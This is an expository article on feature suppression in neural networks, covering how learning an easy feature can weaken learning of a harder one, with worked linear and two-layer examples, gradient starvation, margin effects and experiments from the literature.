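# Feature suppression in multi-task neural networks

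## What feature suppression means and how it is measured

Feature suppression occurs when a neural network learns one useful property of its input and, as a result, learns another useful property less well, later, or not at all. Most research concerns networks that give a single answer. Less is known about multi-task networks, which give several answers about the same input.

An image network might be trained to report both the colour and the shape of an object. Colour is easy because a single pixel of the object is enough to determine it, while shape requires combining pixels from across the object. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape together. The networks learned colour first and shape last. Stopping training early would have left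 them reporting colour reliably and shape poorly, but with more training they learned all three. The slow start on shape doesn't prove suppression, because shape may be harder to learn and might have been just as slow without the colour task.

### Terms

A label is the correct answer attached to a training example. A feature here is a property of the input that helps predict a label, such as the colour of an object or the politeness of a reply. A multi-task network usually has a trunk, made up of layers that all tasks share, followed by a small output module for each task, called a head. Ruder (2017), in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, calls this design hard parameter sharing and traces it to Rich Caruana's 1993 work. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in the trunk.

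Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each adjustable weight, and each training step moves every weight slightly downhill. Once the answers are nearly right, the slopes are close to zero and the weights barely change.

Features differ in predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label. For example, a feature that indicates the right one of two labels in nine examples out of ten has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature, regardless of its predictivity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets in which they could set the two independently. They raised availability by amplifying a feature's signal or, in pictures, by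 enlarging the object that carried it. When the less predictive feature was sufficiently more available, networks came to rely on it. Availability can be roughly estimated even before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network favoured the one that was easier to read from the same network before training, when its weights were still random.

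A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Some reward models must account for several qualities at once. For example, the one in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) learned from judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Three outcomes under one name

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) defines feature suppression as the case where several features are predictive and a model "uses only a subset of them and ignores the others". "Ignores" could describe several cases. The network may never have learned the feature. It may have learned the feature and use it, but devote only a small part of the trunk's activity to it. Or the trunk may carry the feature while the head doesn't use it. These cases need different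 remedies, and a measurement that detects one can miss another.

The same paper has a stricter, formal definition: a trunk suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes. By that standard a trunk that carries shape has not suppressed it, even if every answer the network gives follows colour. Neither definition mentions a cause, so a network that failed to learn shape for want of examples would satisfy both. The causal sense was there in earlier work. Chen (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, reported that a few bits of an easy feature could weaken or fully prevent the learning of others. (Both papers deal with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same image.)

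Testing whether joint training stopped a network from learning a feature requires a single-task baseline, which is the same network trained on the same data with only the shape labels. If the network learns shape when trained on it alone but not when trained on colour as well, joint training caused the failure. If it fails both times, shape was too hard or there were too few examples. The comparison must cover the whole course of training, because a delay and a failure look alike early on. A gap between the two networks shows that the second task did harm, but not that the harm came from how easy that task was. Testing that requires keeping the number of tasks fixed and varying how easy the other features are.

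Variance explained measures how much of the representation a feature takes up. Lampinen and colleagues compute it by fitting a linear regression that predicts the activity of the trunk's units from the value of the feature. Averaged over inputs x, the quantity is

R² = 1 − ‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖² / ‖φ(x)‖²

where φ(x) is the trunk's activity, f(x) is the feature's value and W is the fitted regression. They applied it to a network that read a string of zeros and ones and had two outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network reported both without error on inputs it had not seen. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the outputs and the hard one about 5%, in the figures that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give for this kind of experiment.

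The hard feature's 5% share matters very little for the network's own answers. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activity along the direction belonging to the hard feature, the network's answers about that feature flipped while its answers about the easy one stayed the same, so the network was using the faint signal. Part of the gap between the features also comes from the measure. A network can compute "odd or even" by several routes, and a regression on the final value does not count the intermediate patterns each route produces. Once the researchers counted these patterns and also trained the hard feature first, the gap closed. The measure can even move in the opposite direction from accuracy. In a further experiment with four features per network, each additional easy feature shrank the share of the harder ones, but the network learned the hardest feature reliably only when all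 the others were easy. The easiest feature does not always get the largest share, either. In the colour and shape experiments, one common type of image network gave most of its representation to shape.

A small share matters to people who process the representation further. Keeping only the two strongest directions of activity in the odd-or-even network left the easy feature intact but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance.

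Identifying the remaining outcome, in which the trunk carries a feature that the head does not use, requires two measurements. The first is decodability. The experimenter freezes the network, trains a simple classifier to read the feature from the trunk's activity, and records the classifier's accuracy. This accuracy should be compared with that from an untrained network, because random layers already preserve much of the information in the input. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from a late layer of an untrained image network. After they trained such networks to report one feature, the other features were harder to decode than before training, though accuracy was still above chance. Above-chance accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything from training.

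Decodability shows what information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers give the network inputs on which the features disagree. If every triangle in training was red, for example, they can show it a blue triangle and see which answer it gives. Hermann and Lampinen used test sets in which one of the two features no longer predicted the label. Hermann and colleagues probed their networks with 900 inputs that covered the combinations of the two features evenly. They then subtracted a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on the less predictive feature, because some use of that feature is correct when the two are correlated.

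Two cases show why both measurements are needed. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change their predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the leading components of networks trained on the same task and finds that they generally do respond to the vehicle half, although many readers of the 2020 result had concluded that the networks had not learned the vehicles. In the second case, Lampinen and colleagues put new classifiers on top of trunks that had already learned an easy and a hard feature. The two features predicted the new label equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied on the easy one, although the hard one was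 also available in the trunks' outputs.

Inputs with conflicting features have a limit of their own, which a dispute over image networks brought out. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to follow texture when a picture combines the shape of one animal with the texture of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed one cue at a time instead, measured the loss of accuracy, and disputed the texture bias. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the removals had not done equal damage to the pictures. With the damage matched, all five networks of the disputed type lost more accuracy when texture went. They also point out that a conflict test shows which cue wins when the two disagree, and does not directly show how much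 the recognition of ordinary pictures depends on each. (In this dispute "suppression" is something the experimenter does to the picture, which is a different use of the word.)

### One label or several

Whether two features predict the same label or each has its own changes the mechanism completely. The arithmetic is short. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ both predict one label y, which is +1 or −1, and the network adds them into a single score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With the standard loss for such a problem, log(1 + e^(−ys)), the slope for the second weight is

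−y x₂ / (1 + e^(ys))

The factor 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half. If the first feature is easy to learn and soon brings ys to 5 by itself, the factor drops to about 0.007, and the gradient for w₂ is about 75 times smaller than at the start. The second feature is still useful, but little error is left to drive its learning. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for networks simple enough to analyse.

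If each feature instead has its own label and its own score, s₁ = w₁x₁ and s₂ = w₂x₂, the slope of the loss with respect to w₂ becomes −y₂x₂ / (1 + e^(y₂s₂)), which does not depend on s₁. The network can therefore predict colour perfectly while its error on shape remains at its initial value. In a shared trunk, the gradients from the two heads add up, so once the network has learned colour, the colour gradient shrinks and most of the remaining gradient comes from the shape error.

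*On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) describes the one-label case in terms of information. It trained networks on two digits side by side, with a label for the left digit only. The incentive to learn the right digit is I(Y; X_right | X_left), the information that the right image adds about the label once the left image is known. This is zero when the left image fully determines the label. If the right digit has its own label and the two digits are independent, knowing the left image does not reduce the information that the right image provides about that label.

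Features in real tasks are often not independent. If nine in ten red objects are round, a colour detector already gets most of the shape labels for red objects right, and part of the one-label problem returns. Where the features are independent, suppression needs some other cause. The trunk may have too few independent directions to carry both features, training may stop before the slow feature is learned, or the two tasks may need different trunks. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) attributes poor joint results to a compromise between tasks that need different trunks, and offers as evidence that the gradients of two of its tasks were almost at right angles (a cosine of −0.0002). This shows that the tasks did not help each other, but it is weak evidence that they interfered.

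The evidence so far suggests that, with ample data and training time, networks learn independent features with separate labels fairly well. Lampinen and colleagues' networks had separate outputs and reached more than 95% accuracy on every feature in most experiments. A second task can even undo suppression. Ruder describes "eavesdropping", in which a network cannot learn a feature through one task, perhaps because other features interfere, but learns it through another task where it is easy to learn.

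### Neighbouring terms

Several older terms overlap with feature suppression, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, criticises the informal use of some of them. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to favour simple functions over complex ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that which feature a network learns also depends on the amount of data. Shortcut learning, a term that *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits to Robert Geirhos and colleagues, is reliance on surface regularities instead of the structure the task was meant to teach. Gradient starvation is the one-label mechanism just described; *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Spurious Correlations in High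 Dimensional Regression* (2025) treats gradient starvation and availability as explanations of simplicity bias, which seems the right way to relate them. Negative transfer, as *Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (2025) defines it, is worse performance after joint training than after training on each task alone, and feature suppression is one possible cause of it.

"Feature suppression" also names an unrelated problem with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks used to break a trained network's activity into a few readable components. Their training penalizes the size of the components, which makes them too small. In the simplest case in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a component of true strength g comes out at g − cd/2, where c is the weight of the penalty and d is the number of dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) refitted the sizes without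 the penalty, and they rose by nearly a quarter on average. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) also calls the effect shrinkage, which is a better name because the effect occurs even when no other feature competes with the component.

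## Linear models: two features that predict one label

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Learning one feature can still suppress another, even though the model has no shared layers and has enough capacity for both. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, so linear models are useful for working out when this suppression is permanent and when more training removes it.

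### A large feature and a small one

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the large feature is 4y and the small feature is y. Both predict the label perfectly and differ only in size, so the large one is more available. The model's output is 4y·w₁ + y·w₂, and training minimises half the squared difference between the output and the label. Because y² = 1, the slopes of the loss are

∂L/∂w₁ = −4r and ∂L/∂w₂ = −r, with r = 1 − 4w₁ − w₂

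where r is the remaining error, which is the same for every example. Gradient descent therefore moves w₁ four times as far as w₂ at every step. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 4:1 until r reaches zero, at w₁ = 4/17 and w₂ = 1/17. The size of a feature counts twice, once in how fast its weight grows and once when the weight multiplies the feature. The large feature supplies 16/17 of the output and the small one 1/17.

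Trained on the small feature alone, the model would have given it a weight of 1. Adding the large feature cut that weight to 1/17, which is suppression in the causal sense. The error shrinks as e^(−t) with the small feature alone and as e^(−17t) with both features, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The large feature therefore removes the error before the small feature's weight has grown much.

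How severe the problem appears depends on the test. Setting the large feature to zero leaves an output of y/17, which is small but has the right sign, so accuracy is still perfect. Flipping the large feature's sign changes the output to −15y/17, so every answer is wrong.

### When more training removes the preference

Every pair of weights with 4w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero error, including the pair that ignores the large feature, so the data give no reason to prefer that feature. Gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which gives the large feature more weight. The gradient is zero at that pair, so further training doesn't change the weights. The preference for the large feature is permanent only because the two features are redundant.

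If the large feature agrees with the label in only nine out of ten examples, while the small feature always does, only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 gives zero error. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to these weights, but the model relies mainly on the large feature early in training. The error splits into two independent parts, which decay as e^(−16.7t) and e^(−0.35t). On examples where the features agree, the large feature contributes about 0.61 to the output at t = 0.1, and the small one 0.07. These contributions are 0.14 and 0.83 by t = 5, and 0.02 and 0.97 by t = 10. The measured suppression therefore depends on when training stops, since it is strong at t = 0.1 and almost gone by t = 10.

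When the solution is unique, the size of a feature doesn't matter, because the model can offset a feature four times as large with a weight a quarter as large. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that, when features are noisy and non-redundant, availability hardly biases linear networks but does bias nonlinear ones.

The loss matters here because most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−ys)), introduced earlier, which never reaches zero however large the score s becomes. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a reliable feature that always equals the label and an unreliable one that agrees with it with probability p. Given unlimited training time, the model would ignore the unreliable feature. But they proved, for a close relative of cross-entropy, that the unreliable feature's share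 of the score falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving that share requires squaring the training time. The share falls more slowly when p is larger.

The reason is easiest to see when the two features have the same size and the loss is e^(−ys), the related loss they analysed. Examples where the features agree push the unreliable feature's weight up, and the others push it down. These effects balance when the weight reaches ½ ln(p/(1−p)), about 1.1 for p = 0.9, and it stays there. The preference for the unreliable feature fades only because the reliable feature's weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t, and slowly overtakes it.

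Nagarajan and colleagues also tested for this effect in neural networks. They took a balanced set of pictures and duplicated those in which the unreliable feature agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. This added no new pictures, so the boundary that best separates the classes stayed the same, but the networks relied more on the unreliable feature.

Even very long training sometimes fails to stop a model from relying on an unreliable feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples. Each example had a feature that always predicted the label, a feature ten times as large that was right 90% of the time, and 298 noise inputs. The training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, but accuracy was below 40% when they reversed the unreliable feature's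 relation to the label, and it was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the data.

Puli and colleagues explain this by the maximum margin. An example's margin is ys, the label times the score, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. When a linear model can classify the training set perfectly, cross-entropy pushes it towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A small weight on the large, unreliable feature does this for nine tenths of the examples, and the model can memorise the remaining tenth from the noise. Puli and colleagues proved that this combination needs smaller weights than any that relies more on the perfect feature, provided the unreliable feature is large enough, it has few enough exceptions and there are enough noise inputs.

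They also proved that if all margins are equal and there are fewer inputs than examples, only the perfect feature can have any weight. Squared error is zero exactly when every margin equals 1, so training with it on the same data would lead to the perfect feature. The permanent preference in their experiment therefore comes from the loss they used.

### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where the term comes from, the researchers gave every example of one class a common feature, and a fraction q of those examples a rare feature too. The other class had neither, so either feature was enough to identify the class. Their network had one hidden layer. Let a and b be how strongly that layer responds to the common and the rare feature, and let v be the output weight. During training they grow at the rates

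a′ = qv/(1 + e^(v(a+b))) + (1−q)v/(1 + e^(va))

b′ = qv/(1 + e^(v(a+b)))

The starvation is in the second equation, where a larger a makes b grow more slowly. It follows that b never exceeds q times a. If training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ, an input with only the rare feature gets a probability of at most

1/(1 + (δ/(1−δ))^q)

For a feature present in a tenth of the examples, this limit is 61% when training stops at 99% confidence and 72% when it stops at 99.99%.

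A rare feature would be slow to learn even without competition, so starvation explains only part of this shortfall. One can estimate the two parts by holding v at 1 and giving the rare feature its own label and score. The rare feature would then reach about 90% confidence by the time the common feature reached 99%. Rarity alone accounts for the drop from 99% to 90%, and the shared label accounts for the larger drop from 90% to 61% or less. The limit approaches 100% as training continues, so the theorem describes a very long delay, not a permanent failure. The theorem also needs strong assumptions: examples of one class must point in broadly the same direction, examples of different classes must not, and each hidden unit must respond to only one class at the start.

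The researchers tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened the dogs and darkened the cats, then trained a standard deep network. It classified altered test pictures perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right, worse than guessing. They concluded that the most frequent feature had starved all the others. The result shows that the network's answers followed brightness. Brightness is also far easier to extract than the shape of an animal, however, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of availability. Accuracy alone is also not enough to tell whether the network had learned anything about shape.

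*Gradient Starvation* gives a more general definition, in which strength replaces frequency. The analysis begins with a very wide network, whose weights move so little during training that its outputs are nearly a linear function of them:

ŷ = Φθ

Here θ lists the changes in the weights since the start, and each row of Φ holds the slopes of the output for one training example. The researchers multiply each row by the example's label and apply a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into perpendicular directions:

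YΦ = USVᵀ

Each direction in V counts as a feature. Its strength s is the matching entry of S, and the matching column of U gives how much of the feature each example contains. The network's response to the features is z = UᵀYŷ, the sum of the examples' margins, weighted by how much of each feature they contain.

Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

where the star marks the end of training. In words, making feature i stronger leaves the network with a smaller response to feature j. Cross-entropy alone has no end point on data that the model can separate, so the researchers add weight decay, a penalty of c/2 times the sum of the squared weight changes. The final response is then

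z* = (1/c) S²Uᵀε

where ε lists the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label on each example. A feature's response thus depends on its own strength and on the error left in the examples that contain it. If a strong feature has already reduced that error, the weak one ends with a smaller response.

Their main theorem proves this for a small case. It assumes a linearised network, two labels, cross-entropy with weight decay, and two features of unequal strength. Each feature belongs mainly to one example, or one block of examples, and leaks slightly into the other by an amount δ. Under these conditions, strengthening the strong feature lowers the response to the weak one, unless δ is zero. The proof treats δ as small, drops terms above first order, and assumes that weight decay is small compared with the features' strengths.

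The researchers also tried a two-example case with δ = 0.6, which is not small. They held the weak feature's strength at 2 and raised the strong feature's from 2 to 6, and the response to the weak feature fell. Solving the equations with c = 1 shows the strong feature's response rising from about 1.5 to 3.6 and the weak one's falling by about a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.16.

The theorem does not cover the example with features 4y and y. Multiplying each example by its label always gives the same pair, (4, 1), so the decomposition finds a single direction. A person would describe two features, but under this definition they are one. The reverse can also happen, since a singular direction need not match a property that people would name, such as colour. Hermann and colleagues also object that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. If a feature is strong because it is reliable, some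 neglect of the weaker feature may be correct.

Some later work uses the term "gradient starvation" more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses it to mean slow progress along directions in which the loss curves gently. The paper approximates the loss by a quadratic, for which the error in each such direction decays at its own rate, independently of the others. Features can therefore be learned at different speeds, but learning one does not reduce the error that drives learning of another.

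*Gradient Starvation* trained a small nonlinear network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, a dataset usually called two moons. In one version, the crescents overlap slightly from left to right, so no straight line separates them, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. In the other version, a small shift leaves a narrow gap of 0.1 between the crescents, and the network separated them by horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common regularisers, including weight decay and dropout, did not restore the curved boundary.

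This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the network and the shape of the data stayed almost the same and the main change was that one axis became enough to predict the label. The straight boundary would still do well on new points from the same two crescents, and the researchers suggest that starvation can protect a network from overfitting. The boundary becomes harmful when the horizontal position later stops being informative.

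### Clusters, noise and the margin

The curved boundary did return when the researchers used spectral decoupling, a remedy that penalises large outputs. Puli and colleagues' remedies also work by controlling the margin, and their success might suggest that the pursuit of large margins is the whole problem. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that it is not. They analysed a linear network trained with squared error, which does not reward ever larger margins, on data that fall into clusters. The examples in a cluster scatter around a mean. If the means are perpendicular, the best possible weight along the direction of cluster k has the size

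w_k = π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the length of its mean and σ² is the variance of the scatter, averaged over the clusters.

For two clusters with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, means of length 1 and variance 0.5, the weights are 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. These are the weights at the optimum, so more training cannot even them out. A larger weight brings the cluster's average output closer to its label, which reduces the total error more when the cluster is large. But it also amplifies the scatter in all the data, which adds the same error whichever cluster the weight is for. For the small cluster, the added error outweighs the reduction at a lower weight.

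As the variance goes to zero, the cost disappears and both weights approach 1. The speed of learning moves the other way. Lim and colleagues show that the error along each cluster's direction decays at a rate proportional to σ² + π_k m_k², so less scatter means a larger difference in speed. Their formulas give these values for the two clusters:

| Variance | Final weight, 0.9 cluster | Final weight, 0.1 cluster | How many times faster the large cluster is learned |
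|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 6.3 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Stopping training early on clean data can leave a large gap that longer training would have closed, but much of the gap is permanent when the data is noisy. Lim and colleagues tested the claim about final weights on a small nonlinear network, using four clusters in a plane. The sizes of the clusters affected the tilt of the boundary when the scatter was wide, but only their positions mattered when it was narrow.

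This lasting imbalance comes from dilution, not gradient starvation. The small cluster would get a weight of 1/1.5 = 0.67 if the model were trained on it alone, but it gets only 0.17 here because it is a small part of a noisy dataset. In the formula for perpendicular means, its weight does not depend on the mean of the large cluster, so it would still be 0.17 if the other 90% of the data had the same scatter but no useful feature. Strengthening the large cluster's feature would therefore make no difference, whereas in *Gradient Starvation* strengthening one feature is what suppresses the other.

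With cross-entropy, a strong penalty on outputs pushes every score towards zero, where the model gives probability one half to the wrong label on every example. Every example then contributes equally to the gradient, as at the start of training with squared error. Lim and colleagues proved that, as the penalty grows without limit, the ratio between the weights approaches the ratio that squared error gives. Adding the penalty to squared error shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the boundary does not move. For the two clusters above, the ratio would still be nearly four to one even though training would no longer maximise the margin, so margin bias is not the only cause of the preference.

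Their check on photographs is weaker. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. They compared its test predictions with the true labels and with a "shortcut label" that marked a picture as a waterbird only if it showed a waterbird in front of water. The predictions matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%, whether they trained with cross-entropy, squared error or spectral decoupling. The difference is small, and they had chosen the shortcut label by looking at the network's test predictions, which makes a match more likely.

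The proof is consistent with Puli and colleagues' result, because their data contained a feature with no noise. Minimising squared error leads to that feature, so a strong margin penalty would too. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction is noisy and the squared-error optimum favours the larger cluster. Controlling the margin can remove a preference that comes from cross-entropy, but not one already present in the squared-error solution.

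## How depth and nonlinear units strengthen the preference

In the one-layer model, the feature 4y supplied 16/17 of the output and the feature y supplied 1/17, or 5.9%. A second layer can make this split much more uneven because it changes how the weights grow. It doesn't expand what a linear model can compute, since multiplying by two numbers in a row is the same as multiplying by their product.

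### The same two features with two layers

Replace each weight with a product of two factors, w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, and let the two factors in each pair start equal. The loss is still half the squared error, and r = 1 − 4w₁ − w₂ is still the remaining error. The slope for each factor now contains the other factor of its pair, so a₁ grows at the rate 4r·b₁ and b₁ at the rate 4r·a₁. The products therefore grow at the rates

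w₁′ = 8r·w₁ and w₂′ = 2r·w₂

In the one-layer model, w₁ and w₂ grew at rates 4r and r, whatever their size. Here each weight's growth rate is proportional to its size, so while r is close to 1 both grow exponentially, w₁ at rate 8 and w₂ at rate 2. In the time that w₂ doubles, w₁ grows sixteenfold.

Suppose both products start at 0.001. The error reaches zero when 4w₁ + w₂ = 1. By then w₁ has grown about 249-fold, to 0.249, and w₂ about fourfold, to 0.004. The small feature supplies 0.4% of the output instead of 5.9%.

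The size of the effect depends heavily on the factors' initial values. If each factor starts at 0.001, the products start at one millionth and the small feature ends with about 0.002% of the output. If the products start at about 0.037, the split is the same as in the one-layer model. Above that, the small feature gets a larger share with two layers than with one. Adding a third factor strengthens the preference again. When the products start at 0.001, it reduces the small feature's share to 0.2%.

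The effect of depth in this example also requires each feature to have its own pair of factors, so that growth compounds separately along each feature's path. If both features instead feed a single hidden unit with one output weight, the two first-layer weights grow in the ratio 4:1 and the small feature gets 5.9% again.

### Strong directions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the general pattern for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. They assumed inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. A singular value decomposition then splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into perpendicular directions, each with a strength s. For a two-layer network with a small and suitably aligned start, the network's response u along one direction obeys

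u′ = 2u(s − u)

with time again measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. The response stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, and levels off at s. The time this takes is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic term.

If two directions have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, then by t = 1.5 the network has learned 98% of the strong one and 2% of the weak one. A one-layer network trained on the same data would follow u′ = s − u and would have learned 78% of each by then, so the second layer causes the strong direction to be learned first.

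Learning in stages does not by itself suppress the weak direction. The equation for u includes no other direction, so the weak direction would take just as long to learn without the strong one, and it eventually reaches full strength. The features 4y and y behave differently because they are perfectly correlated, which Saxe and colleagues' assumptions exclude, and because both are learned from the same error. The weak feature's slow start has a lasting effect on how well it is learned only when another feature can remove the error in the meantime.

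Saxe and colleagues compared their curves with simulations that used 32 input patterns and started from small random weights, so the directions interfered with each other at first. The curves approximated the results reasonably well for linear networks and for a network with tanh units, which squash their input to between −1 and 1. They warned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

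*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later work and lists staged learning among the field's consistent findings. According to the review, smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier gradients from small batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the effect.

Networks can also learn in a "lazy" regime, in which each weight barely moves and many tiny changes add up, or in a "rich" regime, in which the weights move far enough to reshape the network's representation. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly changed. The compounding growth in the two-layer example belongs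 to the rich regime, whereas the main theorem in *Gradient Starvation* describes the lazy one, so depth can affect feature preference in more than one way.

Work on nonlinear networks suggests the same. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2026) offers one explanation for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. Training passes close to a series of saddles, points where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss can still fall, and the solution becomes more complex after each one. A solution is simple here if a few hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads can express it. A feature that is simple in this sense can still be hard for a person to see.

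Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, leave the first saddle. They proved that along the best escape route, the strongest direction in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, which means at least twice as strong in the sixteenth layer. The deeper layers therefore begin by concentrating on a single direction, though the theorem does not establish which feature of the data that direction represents.

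### Two inputs with separate branches

Yedi Zhang, Peter Latham and Andrew Saxe studied what happens when two types of input, such as sound and pictures, help predict the same label. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) restates the simplest case, in which each input has its own two-layer linear branch and the network adds the branches' outputs. When the weights start small, the network first learns one input and then stays on a plateau where the other branch is still close to zero.

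Their gradient formulas show how much the first input holds back the second. If each input is a single number, the correlation that remains to drive the second branch on the plateau is

C_y2 − C_y1·C_12/C_11

where C_y1 and C_y2 are the average products of the label with each input, C_12 is the average product of the two inputs, and C_11 is the average square of the first input. The subtracted term is the part of the second input's usefulness that the first input already covers. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the term is zero and the first input does not slow the second.

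We can apply the formula to the earlier example with an unreliable large feature. The feature of size 4 agreed with the label in nine out of ten examples, and the feature of size 1 always agreed. Their correlations with the label are 3.2 and 1, so the network learns the large feature first. The small feature's correlation with the remaining error is then 1 − 3.2 × 3.2/16 = 0.36, so its weight grows at the rate 0.72 instead of 2.

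With products that start at 0.001, the small feature's weight reaches one half at about t = 8, whereas on its own it would do so at about t = 3.5. At t = 5, the large feature contributes about 0.73 to the output and the small one 0.09, compared with 0.14 and 0.83 in the one-layer model. The small feature still dominates in the end, but the large feature's contribution fades slowly. It eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, rather than exponentially as in the one-layer model, because a product of two small factors has a small gradient.

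In this example the network learns the large feature first, although that feature can remove only 64% of the initial squared error and the small feature can remove all of it. Fernando and colleagues use the term "superficial modality preference" for such cases, where the network first learns an input other than the one that would lower the loss most. Their own toy network also shows this preference.

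Zhang, Latham and Saxe found that the plateau lasts longer when the branches join at a deeper layer, and that the preference can become permanent when the network has more weights than it needs to fit the data. The formulas suggest that this permanence arises because a first branch that can fit every training example by itself, even by memorising noise, leaves no error for the second branch to learn from.

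Fernando and colleagues' remedy gives each branch its own extra output and adds a penalty for whichever branch is furthest from its best achievable loss. In the toy network, both branches then grew at similar speeds. The extra output works because, like a separate label, it gives the slow input an error that the fast input cannot remove.

### Varying predictivity and availability

The examples so far are linear in their inputs, and their features differ in strength through a mix of reliability and size. Hermann and colleagues built a data generator that separates the two, then compared linear and nonlinear networks.

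Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. Within each class, the two features are normally distributed with means yμ_c and yμ_s and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6 in the main experiments. A larger μ increases the feature's predictivity, which is the probability that its sign matches the label's. The experimenters fixed predictivity at 0.9 for the core feature (μ_c = 1.28) and varied it between 0.5 and 0.9 for the shortcut.

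A second step sets availability. Each of the two feature values is multiplied by an amplification α and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the network's input is the sum of the resulting vectors. Amplification scales a feature's noise along with its signal, so it leaves predictivity unchanged. In a separate experiment, the core feature was made less available by passing it through layers of a random tanh network, a process called nesting.

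To measure what a trained network uses, they recorded its answer ŷ, +1 or −1, on the grid of test inputs described earlier. Written for answers of this form, the measure is

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

Reliance is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. At about 0.78, it gives the shortcut no weight, even though the shortcut alone is still right more than three-quarters of the time.

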